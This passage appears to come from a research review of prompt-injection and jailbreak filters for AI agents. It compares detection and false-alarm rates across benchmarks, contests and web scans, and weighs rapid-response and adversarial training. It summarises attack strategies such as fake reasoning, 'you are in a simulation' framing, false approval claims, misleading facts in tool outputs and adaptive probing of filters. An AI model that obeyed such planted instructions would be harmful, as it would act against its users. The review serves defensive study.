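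The predictors that Faulkner and colleagues trained themselves were useful for ranking decisions. With the best ranking for each guardrail, an operator could automatically accept the most trustworthy 24% to 36% of decisions with an error rate of at most 10%, and send the rest to a stronger check. But even the best-calibrated predictor's confidence differed from its actual accuracy by about 20 points on average. An operator therefore could not work out a guardrail's accuracy on private traffic from these probabilities, or from a benchmark from another source.

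### Harmful-content guardrails on new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten guardrails on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% on the new ones. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B's accuracy fell by only 6.5 points, and Young calls it the best at generalising.

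Accuracy is misleading here because the two groups contain different shares of harmless text. About 500 of the public prompts are harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones. A guardrail that rarely flags anything will score well on the public prompts and badly on the new ones, even if its detection rate is the same on both. Young's totals allow the detection rates to be estimated separately, assuming that each guardrail handles harmless prompts equally well in both groups.

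| Guardrail | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Estimated detection rate, public attacks | Estimated detection rate, new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84% | 38% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 49% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |

Qwen3Guard and WildGuard missed far more of the new attacks than of the old ones, but Llama Guard's 26-point fall in accuracy comes almost entirely from the different mix of prompts. Granite Guardian was consistent because it caught about half of the attacks in each group. It also mislabelled a third of the harmless prompts, so its small gap would persuade few operators to choose it.

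Even the real falls in score have several possible causes. The guardrails may have trained on some of the public prompts, but Young cannot prove it. The new prompts are also harder, since most present a request as ordinary business or research instead of stating a harmful aim. In one of Young's examples, the sender claims to be from a vendor and asks how to get access to a vendor database. A guardrail given only this message could reasonably let it through.

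Sometimes the definition of an attack changes along with the source. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that ProtectAI's second filter had an F1 score of 1.000 on a test set that overlapped with public data and 0.000 on JBB-Behaviors, a collection of requests from JailbreakBench. The paper treats this as evidence of memorisation. But the harmful prompts in JBB-Behaviors are plain requests for forbidden content, and ProtectAI built its filter to find injections, so the filter could score zero there and still work as intended. Fomin likewise found that it caught 74% of the jailbreaks in his collection but none of the plain harmful requests.

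### A new source or too little variety?

Changing the source changes many things at once, including the wording, carrier text, harmless examples, techniques and sometimes the meaning of the labels. None of these studies varied only the number of techniques in the training attacks while keeping the source and the number of texts fixed. Their results therefore show how much performance depends on the source, but low diversity is only one possible reason for that dependence.

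Experiments that change fewer things at once give mixed results. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) describes a detector trained on injections hidden in Enron emails. The researchers tested it on the same kind of attack hidden in other emails, encyclopaedia articles and web pages, with every document shortened to 100 words. The AUC stayed between 0.9996 and 1.0000. Changing only the surrounding text therefore had almost no effect, although documents of different lengths needed different thresholds.

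Withholding a family of attacks from training doesn't always lower scores much either. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tested a filter on four families of attempts to make a model reveal its hidden instructions, leaving one family out of training at a time. The filter caught an average of 99.98% of the unseen attacks with no false alarms. This was a much easier test than Fomin's, because all four families pursue the same goal and the harmless prompts in training and testing came from the same pool. Akhi's filter, by contrast, did much worse on the withheld types of attack, so leaving techniques out of training can lower scores even when the source stays the same.

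Fomin also tested the probe after leaving whole categories of attack out of its training data, instead of single datasets. For indirect injections, accuracy was 62.3% with one dataset left out and 61.6% with all three left out, so training on the other two had helped little. On the LLMail-Inject entries, the probe scored 9.9 points higher when it had trained on no other indirect injections. Adding a second dataset of the same category therefore doesn't guarantee better detection on a third. For harmful requests, however, accuracy fell from 71.1% to 44.6% when the whole category was left out, because AdvBench and HarmBench are similar and training on either one had helped the probe recognise the other.

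## Does a good benchmark score predict how a filter works inside an agent?

For most filters, an agent's tool outputs are another unfamiliar source. Fomin could retrain his probes with each dataset left out, but a developer who installs a ready-made filter usually has only its published scores, which can mislead. The AI company Mozilla.ai, in *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* (2025), tested ten filters on injections hidden in emails and tables, and recommended PIGuard, which had F1 scores of 0.86 and 0.91. But the harmless examples were prompts from a different dataset, so the test did not measure how often PIGuard flags harmless emails or tables. Judging by its precision, PIGuard also flagged about a quarter of those harmless prompts.

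*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested fifteen downloadable filters, including PIGuard, on the kind of text an agent's tools return. It also used two general-purpose language models as judges.

### Replaying the correct tool calls

AgentDojo supplies a correct sequence of tool calls for each of its 97 tasks. Liu ran these calls without a language model and recorded the 339 outputs. All of them are harmless, because nobody had planted an attack in the simulated accounts.

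Liu then put an injection everywhere that AgentDojo lets an attacker write, such as the description of a calendar event, and ran the same calls again. Liu labelled any output that differed from its clean version as injected and the rest as harmless. Liu had first tried searching the outputs for the payload, but AgentDojo changes the line breaks in long texts, so the search labelled every output containing the benchmark's standard attack as harmless. A filter that caught those attacks would then have appeared to raise false alarms.

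The main AgentDojo test uses three attack templates and has 432 injected and 585 harmless outputs. These counts imply that each template changed 144 of the 339 outputs and left the same 195 untouched, so the 585 harmless outputs are 195 texts counted three times. At a 1% false-positive rate, a filter can flag only one of the 195, so a few unusual outputs can change a result greatly. The 95% interval for one judge's detection rate ran from 27% to 75%. The intervals are probably still too narrow, because they were calculated as if the three copies were separate texts.

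The second agent benchmark, τ-bench, simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline. Replaying its tasks gave 1,533 harmless outputs. τ-bench has no built-in attacks, so Liu added payloads from InjecAgent to product names, which a marketplace seller could write. This gave 584 injected outputs. The third test used 1,200 harmless and 2,435 injected texts from BIPIA, a benchmark by Yi, Xie and colleagues (2023) that hides payloads in material such as emails, tables and answers to programming questions.

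### The leader on one benchmark can fail on another

The table shows the share of injections that selected filters caught at a 1% false-positive rate. Horizon-Labs and Wolf Defender are recent filters for untrusted content that reaches agents. Sheltron is a small filter meant to run locally or alongside an agent, and Prismor's *prompt-guard-1.5b* is a language model fine-tuned on about 10,000 labelled examples.

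| Filter | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 36.0% | 9.5% | 2.9% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 31.7% | 60.9% | 60.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.5% | 73.8% | 90.8% |
| ProtectAI's second filter | 0.7% | 0.5% | 10.1% |

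PIGuard came first of the fifteen on BIPIA and thirteenth on AgentDojo. To compare the full rankings, Liu used Kendall's τ, which has nothing to do with τ-bench. With *n* filters there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. If *C* pairs are in the same order in both rankings and *D* pairs are in opposite orders, then

τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*n*(*n* − 1)/2)

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The 15 filters form 105 pairs. BIPIA and AgentDojo rank 53 of these pairs in the same order and 52 in the opposite order, so τ is 0.01. Without PIGuard, it is still only 0.12. The value is 0.31 between BIPIA and τ-bench, and 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench. With so few filters, τ would have to reach about 0.38 to be distinguishable from chance, so the agent benchmarks could still agree moderately.

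Changing only the attack templates affected the filters' ranking much less. Liu repeated the AgentDojo test with five other templates, and the published detection rates give a τ of 0.85 between the two versions. Some agreement was likely, because both versions use the same harmless outputs and two of the new templates are variants of an old one. Still, a developer could test a filter on every template in AgentDojo and learn little about how it would rank elsewhere.

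The detection rates in the table also reflect favorable test conditions. Like Jacob and colleagues, Liu set each filter's threshold using the test's own harmless texts, which an operator would not have. NeuralTrust warns in its documentation for another filter, *prompt guard oss small*, that the filter's 1% target applies only to the data used to set the threshold. All the attacks were fixed in advance, and Liu expects an attacker who adapts to a particular filter to lower its detection rate further.

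Makers' own scores can be just as poor at predicting how a filter performs in other tests. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* reports that the filter caught 97.5% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate on a private jailbreak benchmark, which Meta built from datasets it had not used for training to see how the filter handled unfamiliar attacks. In Liu's tests, the share of attacks the same filter caught ranged from 10.4% on BIPIA to 78.8% on AgentDojo with the five other templates.

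### How many tasks do false alarms stop?

In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to change a password and pay a bill. The password tool returns a short confirmation, and PIGuard gives it an attack score of 1.00. If the software then drops the message or stops the agent, the task fails even though there was no attack. Liu therefore counted a task as blocked if the filter flagged any of the task's harmless tool outputs. A system that only adds a warning would lose fewer tasks.

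These are the results at each filter's default threshold, with no attacks present:

| Filter | Ordinary text flagged | AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks blocked | τ-bench outputs flagged | τ-bench tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.1% | 0.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
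| Prismor | 57.7% | 6.5% | 17.5% | 46.2% | 67.7% |
| Sheltron | 12.0% | 10.6% | 28.9% | 4.4% | 6.7% |
| PIGuard | 9.4% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% | 20.9% |
| ProtectAI's second filter | 3.8% | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% | 80.3% |

An AgentDojo task has only about 3.5 tool outputs on average, but with a 29.5% false-positive rate, PIGuard still blocks most tasks. Rankings by false positives were much more stable than rankings by detection. Between the two agent benchmarks, the false-positive rankings had a τ of 0.67, meaning about five in six pairs of filters kept their order. Liu concludes that false positives on ordinary text, such as emails and web pages, don't predict false positives on tool outputs. That is slightly too strong, since the published rates give a τ of about 0.34 between ordinary text and AgentDojo. But the prediction can fail badly, as it did for ProtectAI's filter, which flagged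 1.2% of ordinary emails and two thirds of τ-bench's outputs.

Formatting causes many of these errors. AgentDojo returns records with labelled fields, and when Liu deleted the labels from the main test, PIGuard's false-positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7% while its detection rate stayed at about 74%. Deleting the labels would be an easy improvement for an operator, but PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of the injections when its threshold was set for a 1% false-positive rate.

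The 20.0% false-alarm rate covers only the 195 outputs that the attacks left unchanged. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of all 339 clean outputs, which implies that it flagged about 42% of the clean versions of the other 144. A threshold that allows 1% false alarms on the 195 could therefore produce a higher rate on the 144, which most need checking because outsiders can write in them.

A replay can't show whether an agent would recover from a false alarm, for example by trying another tool. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested live agents on 60 longer tasks. Each task requires the agent to follow at least one legitimate instruction from outside, such as a request to log in before paying. Three of the researchers had helped create PIGuard, so they had no obvious reason to make it look bad. The table gives their results with GPT-4o as the agent's model.

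| Filter | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| ProtectAI's filter | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |

Results from live agents confirm the broad pattern in Liu's replays. PIGuard and ProtectAI's filter made the agent almost useless, while Prompt Guard 2 did no visible harm when there was no attack (its apparent gain was four tasks). During attacks, Prompt Guard 2 also made the agent fail many tasks, because whenever the filter detected an injection, the software discarded the whole tool output, including the information the agent needed.

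A reader who chose a filter by the last column alone would pick one of the two that stop the agent from working. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026), an evaluation platform, reports attack success but not completed tasks for the filters it tested on agents. On AgentDyn, PIGuard cut attack success from 40% to 4%, while Meta's Prompt Guard cut it only to 28%. PIGuard's advantage looks much less attractive given that Li and colleagues' agent completed only 10% of tasks with it.

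Geng and colleagues also found that PIGuard reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 42% to 15%. The threshold accounts for the difference between this result and the 2.1% detection rate. At its default threshold, PIGuard caught 73% of Liu's AgentDojo injections but also flagged a fifth of the harmless outputs in the same test.

### What the training data explains

PIGuard's developers retrained it on harmless texts full of suspicious words and published its training data. Liu searched the data for exact copies of benchmark material and found 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. They include 65 of the 75 text payloads in BIPIA's training half and 31% of its clean emails. None of the payloads in the test half appear, and the 95.1% detection rate was measured only on those, so PIGuard had not simply memorised the answers. But the payloads in both halves come from the same source and are inserted into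 the same kinds of document, so PIGuard's BIPIA score measures performance on a familiar source, as a random train-test split would.

PIGuard's training data also contains 53 of InjecAgent's 62 payloads, but only in short prompts, typically 178 characters long, that pair the payload with a generic task. On τ-bench, where all 62 payloads appear in product names, Liu found that PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs with payloads from its training data and 55.8% of those with the other nine.

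Liu concludes that the form of the training inputs matters, not overlap in the attack text. Horizon-Labs, the only other filter with enough public information to audit, is consistent with this. It was trained on structured documents and tool responses with planted instructions. Liu searched the five relevant datasets and found no BIPIA payloads, InjecAgent payloads or AgentDojo templates, yet Horizon-Labs had the highest detection rate on both agent benchmarks.

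Only nine payloads were new to PIGuard, which weakens the comparison of seen and unseen payloads. If the filter always catches or always misses a given payload, wherever it appears, the detection rate for nine payloads has a standard error of about 17 percentage points. Training on a payload could then improve detection substantially without showing up in the results. The searches could also find only exact copies, so PIGuard may have trained on paraphrases of the nine, and Horizon-Labs on paraphrases of the benchmark attacks.

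The explanation fits other filters less well. According to its documentation, Sheltron was trained on agent inputs, but it caught only 20.1% of AgentDojo's injections. Prompt Guard 2's documentation mentions no such training, yet the filter did fairly well on both agent benchmarks with hardly any false alarms. It also did far better on AgentDojo than Prompt Guard 1, which is the same size. Meta reports a large gain at low false-positive rates and credits it to a new training objective, meant to keep the filter from overfitting to its harmless examples, although Meta also expanded the training data.

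The style of the attack matters too. AgentDojo's templates address the model openly and tell it to put their request first, much like direct injections. Prismor, which was trained on two collections of injection prompts, catches these templates inside tool outputs but misses most of InjecAgent's payloads in product names. Liu suggests that the templates' similarity to direct injections explains this. If so, the form of the input was new to Prismor on both benchmarks, and the attack's wording made the difference.

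The audit therefore gives good reason to distrust PIGuard's BIPIA score, and some reason to prefer filters trained on tool outputs. It doesn't show that attack text is unimportant. Training one copy of a filter on payloads as short prompts, and another on the same payloads inside tool outputs, would separate the explanations, but Liu tested only released filters.

### Judges that know the user's request

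A filter that reads only a tool's output can't check whether the user wanted the instructions in it carried out. Liu gave two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the user's request along with the output, and asked whether the output contained an attempt to make the assistant do something the user had not requested. The score was the probability that the model's answer began with "Yes", divided by the combined probability that it began with "Yes" or "No".

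At a 1% false-positive rate, the Qwen judge caught 57.4% of injections on AgentDojo and 54.3% on τ-bench, while the Llama judge caught 55.3% and 78.3% respectively. The Llama model's training data ends six months before AgentDojo's release, so it can't have memorised the benchmark. Both judges were more consistent across the two agent benchmarks than Prismor or Sheltron, but neither matched the much smaller Horizon-Labs. On BIPIA, the Qwen judge caught only 14.9% of injections and the Llama judge only 8.3%.

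These results probably understate what judges can do. Both models are small and old by late-2026 standards, and Liu tried only one prompt. Fomin had already found that a judge's detection rate could change enormously with its instructions. *Cybersecurity for Agents*, a report from DeepLearning.AI, says that Meta's own judge, AlignmentCheck, caught 83% of attacks on a private dataset with a 2.5% false-positive rate. That result can't be compared directly with these because the false-positive rate is higher and the dataset is private.

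Giving Sheltron, a small filter, the user's request did not help. Sheltron can accept the request as a separate input, although its documentation doesn't describe this use. With the request added, its AUC on AgentDojo rose from 0.86 to 0.91, but its detection rate at 1% false positives fell from 20.1% to 9.0%. At the default threshold, the share of τ-bench's harmless outputs it flagged rose from 4.4% to 69.7%. Sheltron had probably never learned to use this input.

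### Attacks that nearly every filter missed

BIPIA sorts its payloads by goal. Some ask the model to perform an unrelated, harmless task. Among the filters whose detection Liu broke down by goal, PIGuard caught 93% of these payloads, Prompt Guard 1 caught 39%, and none of the others, including the judges, caught more than 20%. The filters also differed in which other payloads they missed. Sheltron caught 87% of the payloads that change how the model answers the user's question, for instance by encoding the answer, but only 16% of one group of code attacks. The Qwen judge caught 61% of that group and 1% of the payloads that change the answer.

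Some of these misses follow from how the makers define an attack. Meta labels a text malicious only if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, and it dropped a broader category used in Prompt Guard 1 as too vague to be useful. A payload that just adds an unrelated request may fall outside that definition. The judges' prompt covered unwanted actions and tasks but excluded ordinary requests between people. All of AgentDojo's injections are meant to trigger actions, so a high score there doesn't show whether a filter catches injections with other goals.

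An attack does not have to contain an instruction. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) built 90 cases in which an outsider tries to corrupt the task the agent is already doing. In one, an agent has to settle a refund using the shop's order record, which authorises $899.99. The same harmful result can come from an outright demand for $1,074.99 in the buyer's evidence, a statement that this is the authorised total, or a statement that the displayed price leaves out a repair allowance.

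Zhang and colleagues tested a defence in which a language model finds and removes injected instructions from tool outputs. With this defence, attacks that told the agent what outcome to pursue succeeded 2.4% of the time, compared with 9.5% for false claims about what a displayed value meant and 12.1% for false claims about the current facts. The gap remained when they rewrote the attacks to be harder to detect. They did not test the small filters in Liu's study, but Geng and colleagues tried a similar attack against PIGuard and Prompt Guard, planting false answers in documents that a model used to answer questions. The attack succeeded 81% of the time with no filter, 81% with PIGuard and 74% with Prompt Guard. A false answer can look like any other sentence in a document, and a filter that reads only the document cannot check whether it is true.

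## Do generated attacks resemble those that people write?

All the attacks in Liu's tests were fixed in advance. The LLMail-Inject contest let people attack working defences and learn from each failure, and its entries disguised their text far more often than benchmark attacks do. Most injections on the open web are much cruder than the contest entries, and a filter trained on repetitive generated attacks has a better chance of catching them.

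### An email contest against live defences

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which each entrant wrote an email to the user of a simulated assistant. The assistant then handled a fixed request, such as summarising recent mail, and the entrant won if the assistant sent a specified message to a specified address. In the hardest scenario, the email also had to rank high enough in a search for the assistant to read it, and had to make the assistant leak a figure from another message. Entrants knew which defence they faced and learned after each attempt which steps had worked, but they never saw the assistant's reply.

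Between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 people made 461,640 submissions in two phases, containing 208,095 distinct prompts. In the first phase, about 3,000 of 371,000 submissions (less than 1%) succeeded completely. Emails that a filter flagged made the assistant call its email tool 19% of the time, compared with 4% for the rest, so avoiding detection seems to have made attacks weaker. The comparison probably overstates this trade-off, because some of the unflagged emails faced no filter, only "spotlighting", which marks the email as data and sharply reduced success in some scenarios.

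Microsoft's text classifier was the weakest filter. Two versions caught 60% and 68% of the first-phase emails that had triggered the tool, and under half of those from the second phase. TaskTracker, a probe that compares a model's activations before and after it reads the email, did better. A language model acting as judge caught at least 96% in both phases. Teams that beat the classifier needed 89 attempts on average, while those that beat the judge needed 506. However, at the contest's settings the classifier flagged none of 1,000 real Enron emails, while the judge flagged 5%, so a lower threshold for the classifier might have narrowed the gap.

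### How varied were the entries?

Abdelnabi and colleagues grouped the prompts by the words in them with two methods. K-means produced 500 clusters, and the 20 largest held 1,000 to 3,000 prompts each. HDBSCAN, which can leave unusual texts out, produced 198 clusters and left 92,615 prompts ungrouped.

These figures are evidence of varied wording, but they provide little evidence of varied technique. K-means returns as many clusters as the analyst asks for, so the figure of 500 was chosen in advance. Both methods would also treat a translated or misspelled copy of an attack as new. GPT-5.4 later sorted the successful second-phase attacks by method into just 12 families, such as faking authority or imitating a tool's format. The technique labels that Damianakis and Psounis gave to contest and benchmark attacks are better evidence of variety.

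The contest doesn't isolate the effect of human authorship either, because entrants had feedback, prizes and months to work, while a developer who generates a benchmark usually has none of these. Some entrants may also have used a language model. The paper calls the prompts human-written, but its description of the dataset mentions "machine-generated and user-crafted" attacks.

A model can use the strategies that entrants discovered to write new attacks that work. Abdelnabi and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the 12 families and had it write 500 new prompts, without revising the failures. Ninety of them worked against GPT-5.4-mini and ten against GPT-5.2. But the experiment had no comparison group of prompts written without the list, so it can't show how much the strategies helped. The success rates also don't show whether the working prompts used all 12 families or only a few.

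### What recurs among winning attacks

In a later competition, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took a harmful action and its final answer hid that anything had gone wrong. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The organisers used language models to help group the methods into 27 strategies, and the average attempt combined four of them. The most successful strategy, inserting fake reasoning for the agent to continue, worked in 4.3% of the attempts that used it, only slightly above the overall rate of 3.2%.

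The organisers then looked for nearly identical attacks that succeeded in at least three scenarios. They found 117, in five groups. The largest group had 63 attacks, which told the agent that it was inside a simulation and worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Four of the five groups, including this one, each had a single author. People evidently also repeat attacks that work. A contest gets much of its variety from having many entrants, so its entries may be far more varied than any one attacker's output.

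In the AgentBeats Security Arena, teams competed by writing software around the same attacking model, a small open model called gpt-oss-20b. The model wrote the attacks, following strategies that people had designed. The computing company Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* describes 1,433 winning attacks, which the organisers sorted into ten clusters. Attacks from four of the clusters made up 46% of the total and together succeeded in 14 of the 21 scenarios. One of these clusters, a claim that someone had already approved the request, worked on both an expense-clerk agent and a stock-ordering agent. Each of the other six clusters was concentrated in a single scenario.

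*Adaptive Adversaries*, the organisers' paper (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), reports 3,439 wins in 17,584 scored battles but doesn't repeat the cluster analysis, so the 46% rests on the company post. The two competitions' organisers used different methods to group attacks, so the ten clusters here and the 27 strategies in the other competition don't show that people were nearly three times as inventive as models.

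Jain and colleagues also tested three stronger models as attackers. Together, the three models produced 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best attacker alone. This is weaker evidence for mixing models than it appears, because the pool had three times as many battles. By the paper's counts, no two attackers succeeded with the same text, so pooling just added up their successes. Three attackers using one technique in different words could have produced the same result.

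Even when attacks use the same technique, wording can affect whether they succeed. Lambda reports that about 9% of successful attacks had a nearly identical version that failed, sometimes with only one word changed. A test set with one example of each technique could therefore miss effective attacks that are worded slightly differently.

### Injections on the open web

Attacks outside contests look much more repetitive. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) scanned 1.2 billion web addresses, the source of the earlier estimate of one injection per 100,000. Using this scan and two other sources, they confirmed 15,387 injections and grouped them by shared words into 363 templates. Of these templates, 54 accounted for 95% of the injections, and 144 appeared only once.

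One website can inflate such figures by repeating a template on thousands of pages. The second most common template appeared on 1,463 pages but only two hosts (roughly, separate websites). Repetition is still heavy when counted by host, though. One template, which tells the model to return a fixed text endlessly, appeared on 1,018 of the 2,042 hosts.

The search method used by Khodayari and colleagues exaggerates the similarity. They looked for 3,963 known phrases, many of them variations on orders to ignore earlier instructions, and 99% of the injections they found tried to replace the model's task directly. This search would miss email-style requests like many of those in LLMail-Inject, so the web may contain more varied attacks than anyone has counted.

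About 4,100 of the injections try to stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material, and about 3,100 try to expose automated visitors, so many are not attacks in the usual sense. Only 13 try to steal data. Google searched several months of the same public web archive in a similar way and found mostly pranks, attempts to influence AI recommendations, and simple experiments. It saw few of the advanced methods researchers had published, although detections in its malicious category rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

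Copying can also be a sign that attackers are organised. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint found the same templates on several domains and took this as evidence of shared tools. Neither Forcepoint nor Google found sophisticated coordinated campaigns.

### Why repetition can help the defender

If most attackers copy a few patterns, a defender can stop most attacks without recognising every technique. A filter that matched only the 54 common web templates, 15% of all the templates in the sample, would stop 95% of the injections. Such a filter could be small and need little compute. It might also stay useful for some time, because among affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection in that copy.

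Generated training data is more useful for catching injections on the web than for catching attacks written for a contest. Models asked to write an attack often produce a direct order to ignore earlier instructions, which is also the most common kind of injection that the web scans found. Low diversity in the training data does little harm when real attacks are limited to the same few kinds.

The 95% figure overstates the benefit of recognising familiar phrases, for two reasons. First, the common injections rarely work, so blocking them prevents few successful attacks. When Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of the injections, the models obeyed in only 81 of 5,200 trials. Second, recognising familiar phrases causes false alarms. In the main web archive, only 43% of the phrase matches were real injections. The rest included tutorials and articles about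 prompt injection, which a user might well ask an agent to read.

### Blocking a new pattern from a few examples

A defender can also take advantage of repetition by learning a new attack's pattern before others copy it. In the second phase of LLMail-Inject, the organisers blocked paraphrases of attacks that had succeeded in the first. For each sentence on the blocklist, GPT-4o-mini wrote *k* paraphrases, and the software measured the distance between each paraphrase's embedding and the original's. A new sentence counted as a copy if its embedding was no farther from the original's than that of the most distant paraphrase.

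If a new paraphrase comes from the same process as the other *k*, its distance is equally likely to rank anywhere among all *k* + 1. The chance that it is the farthest, and so escapes, is at most 1/(*k* + 1), or 1% with 99 paraphrases. Abdelnabi and colleagues acknowledge that this guarantee doesn't cover attackers who adapt or who write their attacks in another way. With the blocklist and other improvements in place, teams still solved 11 of the 12 second-phase challenges in the two-email scenario, failing only on the one that combined all the defences with GPT-4o-mini.

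A filter trained on imitations of a new attack can stop more than close paraphrases of it. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) started with one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies. They had a language model write 1,000 imitations per strategy, aimed at different harmful requests, and fine-tuned Llama Guard 2 on these and on harmless prompts. Across three protected models, the attack success rate fell by 99.6% for the same strategies and by 93.6% for variants the filter had not seen. One such variant used Morse code where the training examples used other ciphers.

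The imitations were deliberately narrow, which makes sense once the defender knows what to block. But the unseen variants were related to known strategies, so the 93.6% doesn't apply to a new technique. The false-alarm check used ordinary user prompts, few of which would contain ciphers, so it could have missed the problem in Akhi's experiment, where 24 examples led a filter to flag harmless encoded text.

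*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the security company Sangfor that addresses this problem. Staff confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training texts, half of them harmless. For a new jailbreak technique, the harmless texts imitate its style so the filter doesn't learn to treat the style as an attack. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the old manual process. In two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without staff taking over.

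These threats were jailbreaks and new kinds of harmful content, so the figures may not hold for injections in tool outputs. The process also can't start until someone or something notices an attack, and people still have to notice most new jailbreak techniques, through customer reports, internal tests or published research.

Updating a filter to catch a new threat can also make it worse at detecting older ones, as *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) warns. The problem may be manageable, since the guardrail in *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) still had an F1 score of at least 0.85 on familiar prompts after adapting to new jailbreaks. It adapted in a median of two update steps, but the hardest attacks took up to 38.

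### One new technique may be enough

The filter that covers 54 common web templates stops 95% of the traffic, but that share doesn't measure protection against a determined attacker. Someone who learns how the filter works can choose one of the other 309 templates or invent a new one.

Attacking models succeed much more often when they get feedback. Jain and colleagues gave them up to 15 attempts in each battle. Models that could see their earlier attempts and the defender's replies won 13 of 36 battles, while those that couldn't won none. More attempts help even against the best current models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries, but only 66% at the maximum budget. Neither experiment tested a separate filter, but an attacker can learn from a filter's verdicts in the same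 way, so filters also need testing against attackers who adapt.

An attack that works on a robust model can also work on others. Dziemian and colleagues took 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in their competition, and tried them on the other models. Between 44% and 81% succeeded, depending on the model. None of the attacks collected against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus.

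The argument for repetition applies to attackers who scatter the same text across many pages without knowing which agent will read it. For an assistant that only summarises public pages, a cheap, regularly updated filter may be adequate, because an occasional missed attack does limited damage. The counterargument applies to an attacker who has chosen a particular company's agent and can test attacks against it. If that agent can send payments or read confidential files, the first successful attack may do all the damage, and updating the filter the next day can only protect other targets.

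Many attacks will fall between these cases, with one skilled person finding a technique and others copying it. Rapid response can then stop most of the copies if the defender notices the first success and updates the filter before the technique spreads. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) accordingly treats the defence as ongoing work.

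## Does training on more generated attacks make a defence stronger?

A defender who waits for each new attack before responding is too late to stop its first use. Many developers therefore generate attacks themselves and train the defence on the ones that succeed, which is called adversarial training. This helps only if it also prepares the defence for attacks they didn't generate, and a larger collection may not do that any better than a smaller one. Most of the evidence comes from training language models to resist attacks, not from training separate filters.

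### A larger collection and a weaker defence

In November 2026, researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology compared prompt injections from two published attack generators, PISmith and RL-Hammer (Zorz, 2026, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*). Both generators targeted the same small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each generator's successful attacks, and tested both copies with three kinds of attack that neither had seen.

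| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks in which an attack worked | 385 of 560 (69%) | 187 of 560 (33%) |
| Working attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Working attacks per task broken | 18.5 | 22.9 |
| Test tasks hijacked after training, at worst | 19 of 40 (47.5%) | 11 of 40 (27.5%) |

PISmith broke twice as many tasks and collected two thirds more attacks, but the model trained on its attacks was easier to hijack than the one trained on the smaller collection. The gap is only eight tasks. If the results were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 10% of the time. The smaller collection also gave better results in three of the four setups tested, which adds a little support, although four coin tosses give at least three heads 31% of the time. The experiment is good evidence that training on more attacks doesn't reliably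 help, and weaker evidence that it does harm.

The researchers chose the 40 test tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the unprotected model, so the 47.5% is not an estimate of how often the agent would be hijacked in ordinary use.

The researchers attribute the result at least partly to repetition. Both generators tended to reuse a trick that worked, such as telling the agent it had already finished the user's task, and their checks for variety compared only wording. By the researchers' measure, both collections of attacks stopped becoming much more varied early in training.

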